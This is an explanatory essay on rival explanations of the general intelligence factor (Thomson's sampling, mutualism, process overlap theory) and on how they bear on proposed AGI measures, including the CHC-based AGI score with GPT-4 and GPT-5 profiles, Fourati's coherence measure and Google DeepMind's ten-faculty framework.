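A block-design test that uses 36 bonds, so that $p = 0.36$, will correlate √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 with vocabulary and √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 with arithmetic. Together with the correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, these are the same three correlations that the one-factor model explained earlier with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, because the fractions are the squares of those loadings. Charles Spearman would interpret the 0.64 for vocabulary as the share of variance in test scores that g accounts for, while Thomson would interpret it as the share of the mind's bonds that the test uses.

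Adding more tests would not separate the two theories, because every new correlation would also have the form √(p₁p₂). On Thomson's theory, this holds whether or not two tests belong to the same battery, so the general factors of two varied batteries should correlate almost perfectly. Johnson's finding that different batteries agree counts against the idea that g depends on the choice of tests, but it does not show whether g reflects one cause or many.

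*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) summarises objections to sampling raised by Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards look like nearly the same task, but scores on the two often correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare the rest, which would be surprising if each ability used bonds from all over the mind. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure whether these findings are robust. The objections also assume that you can tell how many processes a task uses by looking at it, which is doubtful.

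Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, object that Thomson never explained what a bond is in psychological terms. They also say that random sampling does not explain the broad abilities between g and the tests. Thomson did allow for these abilities in his later writings, where he described bonds as organised into pools or clusters, mainly through education and experience.

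The psychologist Cyril Burt doubted that Thomson's theory was a real alternative to Spearman's. He argued that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if we describe it as grains. Deary and colleagues agree that the two theories may be different ways of saying the same thing, and note that Thomson ended his 1947 obituary of Spearman by conceding that there was probably a general factor. Burt was right as far as correlations go, but the theories differ about what changing one part of the mind would do. Improving a few bonds would raise scores only on the tests that use them, whereas improving Spearman's g would raise every score in proportion to its loading.

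### Mutualism

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation that needs no overlap between tests. They suggested that abilities which start out unrelated become correlated because they help each other grow. In their main example, language, understanding more words lets a child reason about more things, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean.

They took the mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit from each other's presence. If $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, it grows at the rate

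$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}x_ix_j}{K_i}.$$

The left-hand term describes how the ability would grow by itself, in an S-shaped curve whose speed is set by $a_i$ and which levels off at a limit $K_i$ that depends on the person's genes and environment. The right-hand term adds the growth due to the other abilities, where $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ affects ability $i$. In the basic model the $M_{ij}$ are the same for everyone. People differ only in their limits, and a person's limit for one ability is unrelated to the limits for the others.

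Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}x_j$, so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others. For example, suppose vocabulary and reasoning each help the other with a strength of 0.3. Ana has a limit of 10 for both abilities, and both settle at 14.3. Ben has a limit of 10 for reasoning and 20 for vocabulary, so his reasoning settles at 17.6 and his vocabulary at 25.3. Ben reasons better than Ana only because his larger vocabulary helped more. Across many such children, the two abilities would correlate at 0.55 even though their limits are uncorrelated, assuming both limits vary equally.

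With more abilities, much weaker effects can produce the same correlations. If ten abilities all help each other equally, a strength of 0.08 is enough to make every pair correlate 0.58, because the two abilities in each pair also help each other indirectly through the other eight. Between two abilities alone, the same strength would produce a correlation of only 0.16. Needing only weak effects makes the theory more plausible, because training in one skill usually does little for distant skills. Van der Maas and colleagues add that many of the effects can be absent, and some even negative, without eliminating the positive manifold.

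Gilles Gignac has made two objections to mutualism, the theory that abilities become correlated by helping each other. First, the general factor, g, seems stable from about the age of three, but mutualism implies that correlations should be lower in young children. Second, he thinks it very unlikely that so many separate interactions would produce a pattern that a single factor can explain, and in several datasets he did not find the leftover correlations that he thought mutualism should produce. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. They have a point about the leftover correlations, because equal interactions imply exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so that factor would explain them all. Real interactions are surely unequal, but real test scores don't fit a single factor exactly either. The early stability of g seems the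 more serious problem, because mutualism needs time to raise the correlations.

Studies that follow children as they grow are a better test than correlations from a single occasion. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models* (2024) cites evidence that vocabulary growth benefits reasoning with abstract figures and vice versa, and that growth in one mathematical skill improves another. In 2026 Ren and colleagues reported a similar pattern for fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information. They tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and found that a child who was above their own usual level on one ability tended to be higher on the other later. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), a comment on their study, used simulated reanalyses and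 found the evidence inconclusive. Three tests cover only two periods of growth, and Ren and colleagues did not try to raise one ability to see whether the other followed.

Other researchers compare how well the theories fit existing test batteries. A network model has no factors and links tests directly to each other. Kan, van der Maas and Stephen Levine argued in 2019 that such a model described a standard adult battery better than models with g. The better fit supports mutualism only modestly, because networks are very flexible. A network that kept all 105 possible links among fifteen tests would fit any correlations perfectly, so analysts have to remove links, often after looking at the same data. A link between two adult scores also does not show that one ability helped the other to grow, since the tests might use some of the same processes.

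### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway return to Thomson's idea and specify which processes the tests share. They argue that most hard tasks use executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an automatic response. Other processes are specific to one domain, such as verbal or spatial material. Tests from different domains correlate because many more tasks use executive processes than use verbal or spatial ones. No single process has to be used in every test, so the theory does not include a general ability.

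The other difference from Thomson is how the processes combine. In his model a test score is a sum, so strength in one process can make up for weakness in any other. Kovacs and Conway use item response theory, a family of models that give the chance of solving an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the version that Conway and colleagues present, the chance that person $p$ solves item $i$ is

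$$P(U_{pi}=1)=\prod_{l=1}^{D}\frac{e^{\sum_{m=1}^{C}a_{il}(\Theta_{plm}-b_{il})}}{1+e^{\sum_{m=1}^{C}a_{il}(\Theta_{plm}-b_{il})}}.$$

Here $\Theta_{plm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_{il}$ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and $a_{il}$ is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people in that domain. The item uses $D$ domains and $C$ processes in each. The formula adds the person's levels on processes in the same domain, so a strong process can compensate for a weak one. It then multiplies the chances of passing each domain, so a person has to pass every domain to solve the item.

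A figure puzzle might use two spatial and two executive processes, with every $a$ equal to 1 and every $b$ equal to 0. Someone with spatial levels of 2 and −1 has a spatial total of 1 and a 0.73 chance of passing the spatial part. If both their executive levels are −1, the executive total is −2 and their chance of passing the executive part is 0.12. Their chance of solving the puzzle is 0.73 × 0.12, or about 0.09. Perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 0.12, but raising both executive levels to 1 would raise it to 0.64. Kovacs and Conway call this a bottleneck. Weak executive processes lower a person's verbal, numerical and spatial scores together.

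The bottleneck should matter less to people with strong executive processes, because their failures depend more on the particular domain. So tests should correlate less among people of high ability than among people of low ability. Spearman proposed this pattern in 1927, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis found the expected tendency overall, but only a little more than half of its studies directly confirmed the pattern, and the effect does not seem strong. Deary and colleagues doubt that a general theory of intelligence needs to explain the pattern.

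Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) tested the theory more directly in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*. They reanalysed data from 228 adults who had taken 18 subtests of reasoning, memory and clerical speed. The same adults had done a selective-attention task (responding to an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it), a sustained-attention task (watching for one letter among many) and a task measuring the speed of simple decisions. If g comes from several separate executive processes, selective and sustained attention should each explain a part of g that the other does not.

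Troche and colleagues found no sign of this. Each of the three measures correlated with g, at between 0.25 and 0.34 in absolute value, but they all explained the same part of it. What the tasks had in common accounted for about a quarter of the variance in g, and neither kind of attention added anything detectable. Troche and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities after controlling for the third. For memory and clerical speed it was 0.305, and it was still 0.300 after they removed the influence of all the task measures. The correlations for the other two pairs hardly changed either.

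Three tasks scored by reaction time cannot cover all executive processes, and Troche and colleagues say it would be premature to reject the theory. They suggest that harder tasks relate more strongly to g simply because they use more processes of any kind, which is closer to Thomson's view than to Kovacs and Conway's. Conway and colleagues simulated their theory, reanalysed three datasets of 243, 234 and 945 people, and found a discrepancy between the simulated model and a leading model of executive functions. They attribute it largely to methodological problems in the earlier studies. That explanation may be correct, but the central part of the theory does not yet have clear support.

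Deary and colleagues object, more basically, that "executive processes" is close to being another name for g. Psychologists identify these processes with the same kinds of test that produce g, and working memory and reasoning, for example, have turned out to be almost identical statistically. Deary and colleagues also object that Kovacs and Conway never say how much of the variance in g the overlap should explain, so a brain study could hardly prove the theory wrong. These criticisms are fair, though g has the same problem until somebody identifies its cause. Deary and colleagues accept something like this when they say the tools and concepts needed to understand intelligence are probably not yet available.

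### Reflective and formative constructs

The dispute affects how a general score should be built. A reflective construct causes the test scores. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of several mediocre thermometers whose readings rise and fall together because the temperature changes. A formative construct is calculated from the scores, as an economic index is calculated from companies' results. The index summarises those results but does not cause them.

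With a reflective construct, the data determine how much each test should count. In the example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the most accurate estimate of the factor gives vocabulary about 2.4 times the weight of block design, because vocabulary measures the factor more accurately. Dropping arithmetic would make the estimate less accurate but wouldn't change what is being estimated, just as four thermometers measure the same temperature as five.

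If g is formative, dropping arithmetic changes what the score means. Testers can also choose the weights. Suppose one person scores 90 in vocabulary and 50 in block design, and another scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, the second person is ahead by 72.5 to 70. If vocabulary counts double, the first is ahead by about 77 to 68. Neither ranking is wrong, because there is no underlying quantity that the scores should match. An employer hiring translators and one hiring machine fitters could reasonably choose different weights. A tester can also use data to find the weights that best predict, say, school grades, but must first decide that the score should predict grades.

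A formative g can still be useful, because an index can predict well without being a cause. General scores predict educational and job success whatever g turns out to be. But a formative g cannot explain why a person did well, just as a rise in a stock index cannot explain why the companies in it prospered.

The three rivals to a common cause all treat g as formative, but Kovacs and Conway still treat the broad abilities as reflective. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022) find this inconsistent in *Attention control and process overlap theory*. In Kovacs and Conway's diagram, fluid ability and g both consist entirely of executive processes, and the two often correlate almost perfectly, so it is hard to see why one should be real and the other only an index. Burgoyne and colleagues also think that processes which affect performance on many kinds of tasks can reasonably be called a common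 cause. Their candidate is attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and disengage from what does not. In their reanalyses, it loaded more highly on g than the other abilities they compared. They have worked on attention control for years, so a replication by another laboratory would be useful. They also say that statistical modelling cannot settle whether g is reflective or formative.

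Deary and colleagues suggest that g may be both a summary and a cause. Several unrelated features of the brain could together determine how efficient it is overall, so g would summarize those features, which makes it formative in biology. That efficiency could then affect performance on every test, so g would also be a cause of the scores, which makes it reflective in psychology. This seems the most plausible version of the causal view, partly because nobody has found a single biological source of g. Researchers would still need to show that the brain features act together on all the tests, because Thomson would expect each feature to act on only a few of them.

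This research does not settle whether a single general score for AI systems would reflect a common cause. A general factor in the systems' scores would not be enough to show one, since sampling and mutualism can produce the same factor. Until someone identifies a common cause inside the systems, an evaluator who reports a general score decides which tests go into it and how much each one counts, and should publish those choices and the reasons for them.

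## Building the test on the human ability hierarchy

Some researchers think psychology's hierarchy of human abilities is good enough to use on AI systems now, even though psychologists still disagree about parts of it. The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the paper defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It turns this definition into a score from 0% to 100% by adapting CHC theory, which groups narrow abilities under broad ones and usually puts general intelligence (g) at the top. Kevin McGrew, who put CHC together, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

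### The case for using CHC now

Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so Hendrycks and colleagues think a definition of it should start with the abilities that make up human cognition. They regard the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory as the best-validated account of those abilities. It summarises more than a century of factor analysis, and nearly all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. Psychologists have also built tests for the theory's narrow abilities, and evaluators can adapt these tests for AI.

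Using a list of abilities from psychology also makes it harder to keep changing the criteria for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that these criteria shift as AI systems master tasks that once seemed to require human intellect. Psychologists worked out CHC's main abilities before today's language models existed, so they could not have picked them to make a model look good or bad. Testing narrow abilities one at a time also exposes weaknesses that a system's strengths could mask on a complex task.

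The popularity of CHC among test designers is weaker evidence, because a test based on CHC cannot show that CHC is right. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom's critique of CHC but do not answer it. They may not need to, because an evaluator who wants to avoid overlooking an important ability needs a broad list more than a perfect one.

### How a system earns its score

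The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting when a rule changes without warning. The evaluator tests induction with puzzles about abstract figures, presented once as pictures and once in words. For each version, a system earns 2 points if it does as well as the top 10% of people, 1 point if it is only in the top half, and 0 otherwise.

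Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed dataset, though they often accept existing benchmarks as evidence. For example, a model earns both arithmetic points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and the evaluator has checked that it did not simply memorise the answers. But evaluators can switch to better tests as these appear, and developers cannot train a model on questions that nobody has written yet.

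The disadvantage is that people have to grade the results by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They do not report how closely graders agree, so a difference of two or three points between models may not mean much.

Many of the points are also all or nothing. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, so a system that scores 79% on one earns zero, just like a system that fails all five.

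A score of 100% requires more than most well-educated adults can do, including a top-10% result on the figure puzzles, competition-level algebra and generating short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. They also say their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

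### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The table gives each model's points in each domain and the broad CHC abilities that the domain most resembles.

| Domain (10 points each) | Closest broad abilities in CHC | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Crystallised ability, domain-specific knowledge | 8 | 9 |
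| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Working memory capacity | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
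| Speed | Processing speed, reaction speed, psychomotor speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call both profiles "jagged", with high scores where training data is plentiful and very low ones elsewhere. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, also partly credits GPT-5's mathematical skills and its much larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. The largest gain in any domain was 7 points, for on-the-spot reasoning.

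There seems to be no published score for a model released in 2026. The definition's website, Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a manuscript dated September, still used GPT-5's profile to represent frontier models. The table therefore describes AI in 2025, and newer models may have a quite different profile. The need for hand grading may be one reason nobody has updated it.

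### The zero for long-term memory storage

Long-term memory storage means learning something from recent experience and keeping it. In one test, the evaluator teaches the system an invented cipher, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it to encrypt a message. In others, the system has to reproduce a limerick or answer questions about a 3,000-word story after the same delay. The evaluator must test recall in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

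GPT-5 earned full marks for remembering and rearranging short texts within one session. It earned nothing for storing information across sessions because it had to learn everything again in each new one. That zero reflects how developers built the system more than the difficulty of remembering a short text such as a limerick. The rules don't cover whether saving notes about a user and adding them to later conversations counts as using an external tool.

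Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call such notes a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to make up for a serious weakness. In one of their examples, a programmer puts an entire codebase into the context window, using the model's working memory in place of long-term storage. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and will not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In their other example, a model looks up facts with a search tool because it cannot reliably recall them. The search tool also hides the model's lack of a memory that keeps up with the user's own affairs.

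People use workarounds too. A doctor who looks up a dose is still competent, and a patient would rather have the right dose than an unaided guess. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves allow search on questions about current affairs, which a model that cannot learn after training would otherwise fail. They are right that a workaround matters if it breaks down on longer or less familiar tasks, but the prediction that it will break down could turn out to be wrong. If systems that start every session afresh could manage months of connected work with notes and search, the score of zero would be a poor guide to what they can do.

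The zero has also led to different forecasts. AI Frontiers names visual processing and continual learning (learning new things without a separate round of training) as the biggest remaining challenges, but regards both as tractable. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that as long as AI lacks continual learning, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. A score that has stayed at zero gives forecasters no trend to extend. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

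### How the domains differ from CHC

Hendrycks and colleagues label most of their tasks with the CHC ability each one resembles, so their changes to CHC are easy to see. They merged crystallised ability with domain-specific knowledge and combined three kinds of speed into one domain. They left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. They put image editing under working memory, although they label it visualisation, which CHC places under visual processing.

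Hendrycks and colleagues also added theory of mind, planning, adaptation, the naturalness of a synthetic voice and the avoidance of hallucinations (made-up facts). These are worth 11 points together, and none is labeled as a narrow CHC ability. They added another 3 points for generating images and videos, which they label as imagery, though they acknowledge that people often need tools to put a complicated mental picture on paper.

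Some of these additions make sense for AI. Anyone evaluating a language model needs to know how often it makes things up, whether or not CHC covers that. But research on people does not show that avoiding hallucinations belongs in the same domain as listing many uses for a pencil, one of the retrieval tasks. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for tasks like the pencil one and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations. The more the list departs from CHC, the less the evidence for CHC supports it.

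The most important omission is g, the general factor of intelligence. The total score takes its place, but the total is a formative construct, meaning it is defined by the scores that make it up, so it cannot explain why a system is good at several things at once.

### What equal weights do

A factor analyst would give more weight to abilities more closely related to g, such as fluid reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain the same weight, because fluid reasoning predicts people's performance on other cognitive tests but may not predict AI systems' performance. They describe this as agnosticism about which abilities matter most, and say other weights could be reasonable.

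The weights hardly matter for people, because the broad abilities are correlated. Suppose ten abilities all correlate at 0.6 with each other, roughly the average for people. If one tester weights them equally and another counts any three of them double, the two totals will correlate at 0.996.

GPT-5's score depends heavily on the domain weights. Counting its three best domains (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) double raises its score from 57% to 66%. Counting long-term storage, speed and working memory double lowers it to 49%. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the evaluator divides abilities into domains. If the three best domains were combined into a single domain of acquired knowledge, GPT-5 would score 47%.

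Jolakoski and colleagues grouped the domains differently. They counted reasoning, working memory and speed as fluid ability, and knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory as crystallised ability. They left out vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 46.7% for fluid ability and 66.0% for crystallised ability. They warn that they use these scores to calibrate their model, not as a validated comparison between human and machine intelligence.

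If human correlations are a poor guide to how much each ability matters in AI, they may also be a poor guide to which tasks to group together. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all 4 points for transcribing speech but none for telling whether made-up words rhyme, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Its total of 6 out of 10 misleadingly suggests moderately good hearing. One model's results cannot show how abilities correlate across AI systems, but they show that a domain score can hide uneven performance across tasks.

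Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use CHC as a checklist. Evaluators would then use the ten domains to remember what to test, whether or not the abilities correlate in machines. This is the most convincing defence of the framework, and it justifies reporting the results for each ability. It does less to justify the total score, because a checklist does not determine how much each item should count.

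### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten domains but objects to taking their average. In an average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati thinks that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so he uses a family of means that penalise weak domains. If $s_i$ is a system's percentage score in domain $i$ and there are $n$ domains, the generalised mean is

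$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to low scores. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. With $p = -1$, it gives the harmonic mean. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, the arithmetic mean is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%.

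GPT-5's domain scores, in percent, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57%, but their geometric mean is zero because the storage score is zero. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny constant to keep the mean from becoming zero. The result depends on the constant he chooses. Replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives about 15%, close to his figure, but 0.01% gives 24% and 1% gives 39%.

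Fourati's main measure avoids most of this problem by averaging the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure is one point above the current total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. He prefers this measure because the arithmetic mean hides gaps, while the harmonic mean gives both models zero and so hides GPT-5's progress over GPT-4.

An analogy that Hendrycks and colleagues use supports Fourati's objection. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, whereas an average lets high scores make up for low ones. They also warn that a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

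Fourati's measure, however, depends heavily on one doubtful number, GPT-5's score for storage. If that score had been 1% instead of zero, GPT-5's average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to about 36%. A storage score of 30% would have raised the measure to about 54%, but the average only to 60%. Fourati tries the same change on an imaginary successor to GPT-5 and presents the large gain as a merit of the measure, since it rewards fixing the worst weakness. But a grader who allowed saved notes might award some of those storage points without any change in the model.

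The measure also treats a zero as a complete lack of ability, when it may only mean that a system narrowly missed a threshold. Splitting domains more finely makes this worse. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within auditory processing, GPT-5's score drops from about 60% to nearly zero because it earned nothing for three abilities worth one point each. Some weaknesses do limit everything a system does, but lacking a sense of rhythm does not stop a program from writing software.

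His evidence that abilities limit each other comes mainly from the positive correlations among people's test scores, which have several rival explanations. He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its average. For GPT-4, he uses a different benchmark, on which it scored about 6%. These matches are weak support because a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

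### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined in June 2026 whether competing definitions of AGI supported the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. The CHC-based definition did not, nor did definitions based on levels of capability or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be decided without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Another position rejected the idea of a yes-or-no answer.

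The claim and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both refer to a well-educated adult, but the definition requires competence in every domain, and the claim only on "many" tasks. GPT-5 could satisfy the claim through its reading, writing and mathematics despite scoring zero for storage.

Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and he acknowledges that other people still need to apply his method and compare their results. He used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the audit provides little evidence about newer models. His general point does not depend on the scoring. More evidence about what AI systems can do may not end the dispute, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different views about what matters.

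He therefore argues that public bodies should ask who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. For the CHC-based definition, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tasks, set the thresholds and graded both models. Anyone else may grade a model too, but nobody has the authority to decide whose grade counts. This is a minor inconvenience for a researcher comparing two models, but it would be a serious problem for a contract that changes the parties' rights when AGI arrives, because each side could hire its own grader.

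## Using a working list of cognitive faculties

A more modest view is that no theory of intelligence is settled, but cognitive science already offers a list of abilities good enough to start measuring AI systems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues take this view in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They divide general intelligence into ten "cognitive faculties" and propose comparing each AI system with a sample of people on every one. They think earlier attempts, including the CHC-based definition, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

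### The ten faculties

CHC comes mostly from correlations between test scores. Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. They treat eight of their ten faculties as building blocks and the other two as composites that use several of the eight together.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting images, sounds and text |
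| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, such as controlling a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions and inferences |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own abilities and limits, and monitoring one's own thinking |
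| Executive functions | Planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They write that their goal "was not to create *the* definitive account of all of cognition", and they expect to revise the list. Some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI, and AI systems have some abilities that people lack. The list already includes one of these abilities. Language models receive text directly, rather than through sight, hearing or touch as people do, so Burnell and colleagues count text as a separate kind of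 perception. They ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a human reader does.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties, although it is a broad ability in CHC, because an AI system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. They still want evaluators to measure speed on every kind of task. They also leave out creativity, because people disagree about whether a new idea is any good.

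### What a system accomplishes, not how

The faculties describe what a system can accomplish, not how, so evaluators can use the same list for systems with very different designs. For example, psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues do not, because these are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not have. They ask only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They also want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A built-in feature that saved notes between conversations would count towards memory, whereas the CHC-based definition leaves unclear whether it should.

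Testing the whole system can make a score harder to interpret. If a system looks up the answers to history questions online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution, but they want evaluators to consider the tools for each test separately and to give the people in the comparison the same tools. They also accept that a model's measured intelligence depends on the software around it, which is awkward because people don't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

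Their definition of reasoning doesn't quite follow the rule of ignoring how a system works. They say automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, but a correct answer to a logic puzzle looks the same whether the system reasoned or matched patterns. Unfamiliar puzzles would help distinguish the two, since pattern matching should fail more often on them. But an evaluator who uses them for this purpose is asking how the system works.

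### From test scores to a profile

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, the system attempts many tasks, each aimed at one faculty so that a low score points to a specific weakness. The questions stay private to keep them out of training data, and an independent third party checks the tasks and the results. The tasks range from easy to hard for people and come in several formats, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores.

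People then do the same tasks with the same instructions and answer format. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want to cover the whole range of human ability, but also to compare AI with people who have the knowledge that real-world tasks require. Including adults who left school earlier would probably raise a system's standing on tests of knowledge, even though the system would be no better.

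In the last stage, the evaluator calculates what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The table shows these percentiles for two hypothetical systems.

| Faculty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35 | 64 |
| Generation | 90 | 67 |
| Attention | 60 | 63 |
| Learning | 12 | 62 |
| Memory | 97 | 70 |
| Reasoning | 85 | 66 |
| Metacognition | 20 | 60 |
| Executive functions | 45 | 64 |
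| Problem solving | 88 | 71 |
| Social cognition | 70 | 68 |
| Median | 65 | 65 |

System A's learning percentile of 12 means that it did better than 120 people in a sample of 1,000. It does not mean that A answered 12% of the questions correctly or learns 12% as well as a person. A is below the human median on four faculties and would be a poor choice for a job that requires learning a new procedure, even though both systems have a median of 65, which suggests that each is somewhat better than most people. A's learning percentile could fall to zero without changing its median.

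Percentiles also distort the size of an improvement. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. Going from 70 to 80 points moves a system from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but going from 90 to 100 moves it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile cannot rise.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This understates the system's performance, because few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties correlated with each other at 0.6 in people, roughly as the broad abilities do, only about one adult in eight would be above the median on all of them. About one in 20,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, which is the standard Burnell and colleagues describe for a system that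 can match almost anyone.

They also want every score to come with a measure of its uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty comes from the size of the human sample. A system that is better than half of all adults could easily place anywhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles in a sample of 100 people, but would usually be within three points of the 50th in a sample of 1,000. Another source is the AI system, which may do a task well once and badly the next time. Google DeepMind launched a benchmark for this kind of unreliability in November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time.

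### The competition for missing tests

Good benchmarks already existed for perception and problem solving, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, therefore ran a competition with $200,000 in prizes. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, to be submitted between 17 March and 16 April.

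GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning company, Eros Innovation. GAUGE measures how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. A model can do the first without the second, by saying that it is uncertain and then answering anyway. The winners tested eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

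Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of its creators, describes it as a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrote that it should have gathered gold earlier, but then kept building a farm it could no longer finish in time. This looks like a failure to change plans, which the game was meant to detect.

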